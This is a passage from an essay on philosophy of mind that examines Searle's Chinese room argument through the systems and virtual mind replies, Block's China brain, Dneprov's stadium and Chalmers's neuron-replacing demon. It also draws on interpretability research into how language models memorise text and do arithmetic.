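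That restriction does not affect Searle's main reply. Searle never claimed that the rules would be inefficient, and a compact method is still a set of rules about the shapes of symbols. The man in the summation room can follow the pamphlet without knowing what any numeral stands for.

Block also doubted that avoiding exponential growth is enough for intelligence. He imagined a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. The computer uses a general method, solving the same equations over and over, so its work need not grow exponentially. Block thought such a machine "is not doing philosophy", though it controls a robot that behaves exactly as the philosopher would. Someone who accepts the systems reply may disagree, because the calculation reproduces everything that happens in the philosopher's brain.

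The physical impossibility of the table does not settle what understanding is. If the laws of physics made perfect forgeries of paintings impossible, we could trust every painting that looked genuine, but we would still need to know what makes one genuine. Similarly, Shieber's calculation can justify confidence that a fluent speaker is not retrieving whole conversations, but it cannot show whether the speaker's actual method amounts to understanding.

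### What language models store and what they work out

The translation model has 7 billion parameters and takes up 112 billion bits, far too few to hold a table of conversations. By Shieber's way of counting, a table of that size could cover about seven words of conversation.

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce certain passages word for word. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much models could memorise by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they neared this limit. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

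The largest models in that study had about 1.5 billion parameters. If larger models can memorise the same number of bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can memorise about 25 billion bits. Meta trained a Llama 2 model of that size on about 2 trillion tokens of text. At 5 bits per word, this text contains over 7 trillion bits, so the model could have stored about a third of one percent of it.

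In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the methods inside one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified *features*, patterns of activity that tend to occur with a particular idea or kind of word. When the model added 36 and 59, some features tracked the approximate size of the sum, while others gave its last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

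The part that found the last digit worked like a small lookup table, much like the table of single digits in Levesque's pamphlet. The model also used it outside explicit sums, for example to predict a journal article's year from its volume number. Stored answers and methods are therefore compatible, since a method can include a small table and use it for many purposes.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features, related to smallness and to opposites, were active in all three languages, while others determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity related to opposites with activity related to synonyms, the model gave a synonym instead. This is good evidence that the model does not keep separate answers for each language. However, their technique gave them satisfying insight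 into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model may also compute answers without a general method. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that several language models did arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, such as one that responds when the answer falls within a certain range. They called this a "bag of heuristics", and considered it neither memorisation nor a single reliable procedure. It is closer to Block's bag of tricks than to Levesque's pamphlet.

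Levesque would accept a bizarre method as addition if it worked for numbers of any length. Language models that answer immediately do not meet that standard, because they make more mistakes as the numbers get longer. Models often do better when they write out the steps, as most people do when adding long numbers.

A supporter of strong AI can argue that the shared features begin to explain how symbols acquire meaning, since the same internal activity connects "small" with its French and Chinese equivalents and helps produce a suitable answer in each language. Searle could reply that the researchers, who know what the words mean, chose to label that activity "smallness", and that inside the machine it is one set of numbers leading to another. The experiments give both sides a more accurate description of the program, but the two sides disagree about whether running any such program could amount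 to understanding.

An operator could add 36 and 59 himself in a few seconds, but running the 7-billion-parameter model by hand to find the sum would take him thousands of years. If the model adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, his calculations would include a rough estimate of the sum and a separate step for its last digit, but he would probably recognise neither.

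## Whether the operator's ignorance tells us anything about the system

An operator running a language model by hand could add 36 and 59 without knowing that he was adding. Most of Searle's critics accept that the operator could also produce good Chinese without understanding it. But Searle also has to infer from the operator's ignorance that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If that inference fails, running a program by hand is a poor test for understanding, however fast the operator works.

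### A stadium and a nation

In *The Game*, Dneprov (1961) took the same step with a crowd of 1,400 students, all delegates to a Soviet congress of young mathematicians. Professor Zarubin arranges them in sections on the grass and gives them rules for passing on binary numbers. The narrator has to repeat the first four digits of each number he hears to the next team and drop the rest. He handles about 75 numbers. If everyone worked at his rate, the students processed about 100,000 numbers, a twentieth of what 1,400 people could manage in four hours at ten seconds per number.

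The next day, Zarubin tells them they had been the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgians held the program, the Ukrainians the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary. None of them knew Portuguese, yet their translation was correct except for the last word, which was nonsense, apparently because a bored student had gone home early.

Zarubin concludes that machines cannot think. A student called Golovin objects that the delegates had each acted as a single neuron, and nobody claims that a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin answers that, in that case, the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to anyone there.

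Golovin anticipated the systems reply by nineteen years, and Zarubin mocked it without answering it. A thought produced by many neurons does not float in the air between them, and Golovin need not claim that the crowd's thoughts did. Zarubin may still be right about the stadium, since a program that looks up words and applies grammar rules to one sentence is a weak candidate for thinking. But this doubt rests on what the program does, and the students' ignorance does not strengthen it.

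Zarubin also appeals to Turing to support the idea that one must become a machine to find out whether machines think. Turing discussed this idea in 1950, but as an extreme form of an objection he rejected.

In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) argued against *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. He imagined a human-looking body whose head contains lights, buttons and a crowd of little men. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. When the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Each of the others carries out a similar line of a table that describes how a particular person would react to anything. Block then replaced the little men with the billion citizens of China, who communicate by radio and read the current state from satellites.

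In the better-known version with telephone calls, each citizen stands for a neuron instead of a line in a table, which requires far fewer people. A table needs a line for every combination of state and input, and a system with only thirty on/off parts has more than a billion combinations. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that an adequate table would need at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people. Using one person for each neuron would take about a hundred times the population of China.

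Block also considered the objection that his nation would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. He replied that we might meet intelligent beings who seem almost inanimate until time-lapse films show them talking, and who turn out to be saying that they can make sense of us only by watching films of us in extreme slow motion. He thought treating time scale as important "seems crudely behavioristic", meaning that it judges a mind only by its outward behaviour.

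Block drew a more cautious conclusion than Zarubin. He claimed only a "prima facie doubt", meaning a doubt that stands until someone answers it, about whether the nation would have any mental states, especially experiences such as pain. He admitted that a brain seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men does. But we know from our own case that brains have them, and we don't know this about nations. The nation's winces are not evidence of pain, because its designers built it to wince as we do. He therefore left it to functionalists to give a reason to believe that the nation feels anything.

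Block's argument about the nation doesn't depend on what any individual citizen knows. He could therefore consistently press the systems reply against Searle later, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he was one of the first to do so. Someone can doubt that the nation feels pain and still deny that the operator's ignorance settles whether the room understands Chinese.

### The operator who has learned everything by heart

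Searle imagined an operator who has memorised the whole system, so that the man and the system are no longer separate. If this man understands no Chinese, Searle argued, neither does the system, because it is only a part of him. No human could memorise that much, but Searle's reasoning can be judged without considering this limit.

Some of Searle's opponents answered that the man would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers and that somebody is asking about a restaurant, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, since the man runs it by following rules in English.

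Searle is right that the operator's rules deal only with characters. They can't help him if someone sets a hamburger in front of him and asks in written Chinese what is on the plate. Some critics would therefore connect the program to a robot with a camera and legs. In reply, Searle imagined the operator inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he knows neither fact. Searle concluded that the robot has no thoughts. But the robot walks even though the operator doesn't know he is moving its legs. We can't infer from his ignorance what the robot can do, so Searle needs a reason to think we can infer from it what the robot understands.

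Searle also complained that the systems reply begs the question. He argued that its only ground for crediting the system with understanding is that a program leads from the right questions to the right answers. If that were enough, we would also have to credit the stomach with understanding, since it can be described as processing information. A critic can reply that a stomach cannot discuss a story about a restaurant. Searle's complaint is fair against someone who simply asserts that the system understands, but not against someone who says only that he has failed to rule this out.

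### Copeland on parts and wholes

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), Copeland objected only to the reasoning in Searle's original argument, since he also thought that Schank's program understood nothing. He compared the argument to concluding that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because one of its cleaners has never done so. The conclusion might be true, but it does not follow from the fact about the cleaner.

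The story of the memorising operator makes the argument valid by adding the premise that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland named this the Part-Of principle, pointed out that Searle never defends it, and offered a counterexample. Researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of past and future. The man sees the proofs appear on a screen but cannot understand them, so he cannot prove the theorems even though a part of him can.

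Searle could say that the man can now prove theorems too, without realising it. But then the man's sincere denial would not be evidence that he lacks this ability, and the operator's denial would not be evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese.

The philosopher Larry Hauser has questioned the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, suggesting that he might understand it without knowing that he does. Similarly, some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain say that they see nothing in part of their field of vision, yet can point accurately to objects there. The comparison is imperfect, because these patients can act on the visual information, whereas the operator cannot act on anything he reads in Chinese. If an operator who had memorised the rules received a note in Chinese warning that the building was on fire, he would write a sensible reply but would not know to leave.

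Damper raised a related doubt in a later article, *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but not yet Buried*. As a child he had learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He questioned whether it is obvious that the memorising operator understands nothing. But a child can check the tables against rows of apples, while the operator has nothing to check his characters against. Any understanding in his head would be cut off from everything else he knows, which makes it more natural to attribute it to a second mind than to him.

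Copeland found a further mistake in Searle's use of human simulations against neural networks. Searle himself distinguished simulating a thing from duplicating it, which means a simulation can lack something the original has. So even if people simulating a network by hand produced no understanding, the network itself might still understand. This objection does little to defend the view that present language models might understand, because they run as programs on digital processors, and an operator working through one by hand performs the same arithmetic as the processor.

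### Two minds in one head

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole and Block both argued that the operator would not become the system by memorising it. They thought the result would be more like multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head.

Cole supported this by arguing that the Chinese answers would not describe the operator. If people outside ask in Chinese how tall the room's occupant is, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao, the operator's memories and opinions play no part in producing the replies. Cole also imagined one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs and the Korean answers another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If these are two minds, they cannot both be the operator's.

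In the blog post *Searle's Inside Man*, zinbiel separates the operator from the system by giving the room one slot for Chinese and another for English. Someone asks through each slot whether the room knows what they have been discussing. The English reply is that the operator suspects it was Chinese. The Chinese reply is "of course". The operator's brain produces the English reply without any influence from the rulebook. zinbiel compares the operator's view of the conversation to seeing a film one pixel at a time. But the Chinese reply is no better as evidence of whether the room understands, because a good enough program would produce it whether or not anything understood the question.

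Cole also reversed the thought experiment by imagining that each neuron in his own brain was conscious and thought only in Chinese. These neurons would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce somebody who understands English, but they would be wrong, since Cole does. The example assumes that neurons could have minds, but only to show that a worker can know every detail of his job and still be mistaken about what the work produces.

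Haugeland drew the same distinction between a mind and whatever carries out its operations. According to the encyclopedia, he thought Searle was asking what it would be like to implement another mind consciously, step by step. The answer describes the implementer's experience but leaves open whether there is another mind and what it understands. Philosophers call replies of this kind the *virtual mind reply*, because they hold that a running program might create a mind distinct from both the operator and the physical system, as one games console can run two characters with different abilities.

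Damper reports that Harnad considered the memorising operator decisive against the systems reply, and dismissed the idea of a further system inside the man's head as ad hoc "heroics". The accusation would be fair if critics claimed that good answers in Chinese proved there was a second mind. But they need only describe a possibility that Searle has not excluded to block his proof, because he claims that no program can be enough for understanding.

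Penrose doubts that understanding could arise without affecting the operator's own consciousness. This doubt is harder to dismiss because an operator who has memorised the instructions performs every step consciously, whereas Copeland's usual comparison is with the unconscious processes that enable us to catch a ball. But the operator is conscious of one multiplication after another, and nothing in his instructions converts the results into beliefs he can express in English. He would therefore have no way of noticing the understanding if it were there. Penrose has given a reason to find a second mind in the operator strange, but has not shown that the operator would detect it.

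### An experiment with a memorised table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2005 study in which the psychologist Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply on real people. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a kind of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. In a field of five numbers, for example, addition works like moving the hand round a clock marked 0 to 4, so 3 plus 4 gives 2. Kaernbach used letters instead of numbers, so participants might learn that D and E together give C without knowing that they were adding. They worked from a table at first and eventually memorised the rules.

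The participants who did not know what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of their meaning. Kaernbach compared how long they took over different problems with the times of a control group who had been told what the letters stood for. If some part of an uninformed participant had understood the arithmetic, that participant might have been slow and quick on the same problems as someone knowingly doing it. The patterns matched closely, but Kaernbach could explain the match by how much people had to hold in memory and by how one response prepares the next. Both depend only on the symbols, and he found no evidence of hidden understanding.

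This is good evidence that people can follow memorised rules without learning what they mean. It is weak evidence against a virtual mind, because defenders of that reply are talking about programs that can hold a conversation, and few would expect a mind to arise from a small table of letters. Reaction times are also an indirect measure, and a second mind working through the same brain might not have its own pattern of delays.

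### Replacing a brain with one operator

Chalmers described a series of changes that leads from an ordinary Chinese speaker to something very like the Chinese room. First, a tiny demon replaces one of her neurons, watching for signals from the neighbouring neurons and sending whatever signal the missing one would have sent. Other demons gradually replace the rest. The demons then begin to merge, with one taking over a neighbour's work and keeping track of both neurons on slips of paper. In the end, a single very fast demon runs about the skull, reading and altering billions of slips, and the woman behaves as she always did.

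According to the encyclopedia, Chalmers calls this demon a mere "causal facilitator" and thinks its own consciousness is irrelevant to what the system experiences. He also used such intermediate cases against Block. Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues explain in *Ep. 222* of their philosophy podcast that anyone who says the final system has no experience must explain what a creature halfway there would experience. If experience vanished all at once, a single neuron would have made the difference between having experience and having none. If it faded, the woman would at some stage sincerely describe a bright red while seeing a dull pink, although nothing was wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers thought both outcomes were logically possible but very unlikely.

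Searle was willing to accept something like the second outcome. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined surgeons replacing a brain with silicon chips, and suggested that the patient might go blind while hearing his own voice say that he sees a red object. But if each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, it is hard to see what in the patient's head could notice the blindness. Chalmers's argument does not prove Searle wrong, because Searle can insist that neurons have powers the chips lack.

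The beginning of the series damages Searle's argument more than the end. When one demon has replaced one neuron, nobody, including Searle, would deny that the woman understands Chinese, yet the demon knows none. Someone can therefore help to run a system that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. The last demon does all the work instead of a tiny fraction of it, but like the first, he is ignorant because he handles signals and slips of paper without being told what they are about.

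An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If the demon would deny knowing Chinese whether or not the system understands it, somebody who gave the system a 30 percent chance of understanding before hearing the denial should still give it 30 percent. For the denial to count as evidence, Searle has to show that if the system understood Chinese, the operator would be aware of that understanding. He meant to guarantee this by having the operator memorise the system, but that works only if a person can report everything that any part of them understands.

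### Slowing the demon down

The argument so far has not depended on the demon's speed. If he updates 10<sup>11</sup> neurons every thousandth of a second, he has 10<sup>−14</sup> seconds for each. Light travels three thousandths of a millimetre in that time, so no physical creature could move around a skull that fast. An operator who took ten seconds over each neuron would be 10<sup>15</sup> times slower.

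It takes about fifty halvings to slow the demon by that factor. Suppose her body and surroundings slow down with him, so that questions still arrive at the right moment. After each halving, he passes on the same signals in the same order, and she gives the same answers. Searle would say that her understanding disappeared when the demons replaced her neurons, before anyone slowed down. Bennett's view that an experience needs many parts to be active together would mean that the experience was lost when one demon replaced the many, also before the slowing. Only someone who thinks understanding requires a certain absolute speed has to say that she lost it during the halvings. Dennett does not have to, because he cared about speed relative to the surroundings, which has not changed.

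A series of small steps can cross a real boundary. Halving the frequency of red light fifty times would also reduce it to that of the waves a man produces by pumping a magnet once every two or three seconds, and the first halving would make the light invisible. But the limits of the human eye explain that boundary. Harnad's complaint about critical speeds applies here too, since nobody has explained why understanding should end at a particular halving.

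Critics who complain that the room is slow have therefore chosen a weaker objection than they need. If the operator's ignorance is no evidence about the system, making him faster would not change that, because he would still be reporting only on himself. This stronger objection also applies to a program like Schank's, which a real person could work through in days or months. There may be good reasons, apart from the operator's report, to think that such a program understands nothing.

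The philosopher John Preston, whom Damper discusses, thought that critics misunderstand Searle when they object that a person could not work fast enough or memorise so much, because these limits are irrelevant in principle. Damper disagreed because he thought nobody could know what it would be like to perform a feat so far beyond human powers. Their dispute is about whether we can trust Searle's description of the operator, but Copeland's objection applies even if that description is accurate.

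### What running a program by hand can show

When Zarubin reveals what the students in the stadium have done, someone in the hall protests that people cannot carry out a task without understanding what they are doing. The students are a good counterexample, as are the wartime clerks who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followed Turing's codebreaking instructions without needing to know what the instructions achieved. A person who carries out a program by hand shows that performing its steps requires no understanding of its subject.

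Both Searle and supporters of strong AI need the operator to be able to run the program without knowing Chinese. If any step required an operator who already knew Chinese, the program would not explain how anything comes to understand Chinese, because it would rely on the understanding it was meant to explain.

Doing a single multiplication from the translation model is enough to show that it requires no Chinese, and nearly all the other steps are of the same kind. The operator can therefore establish this without finishing a sentence or living for thousands of years.
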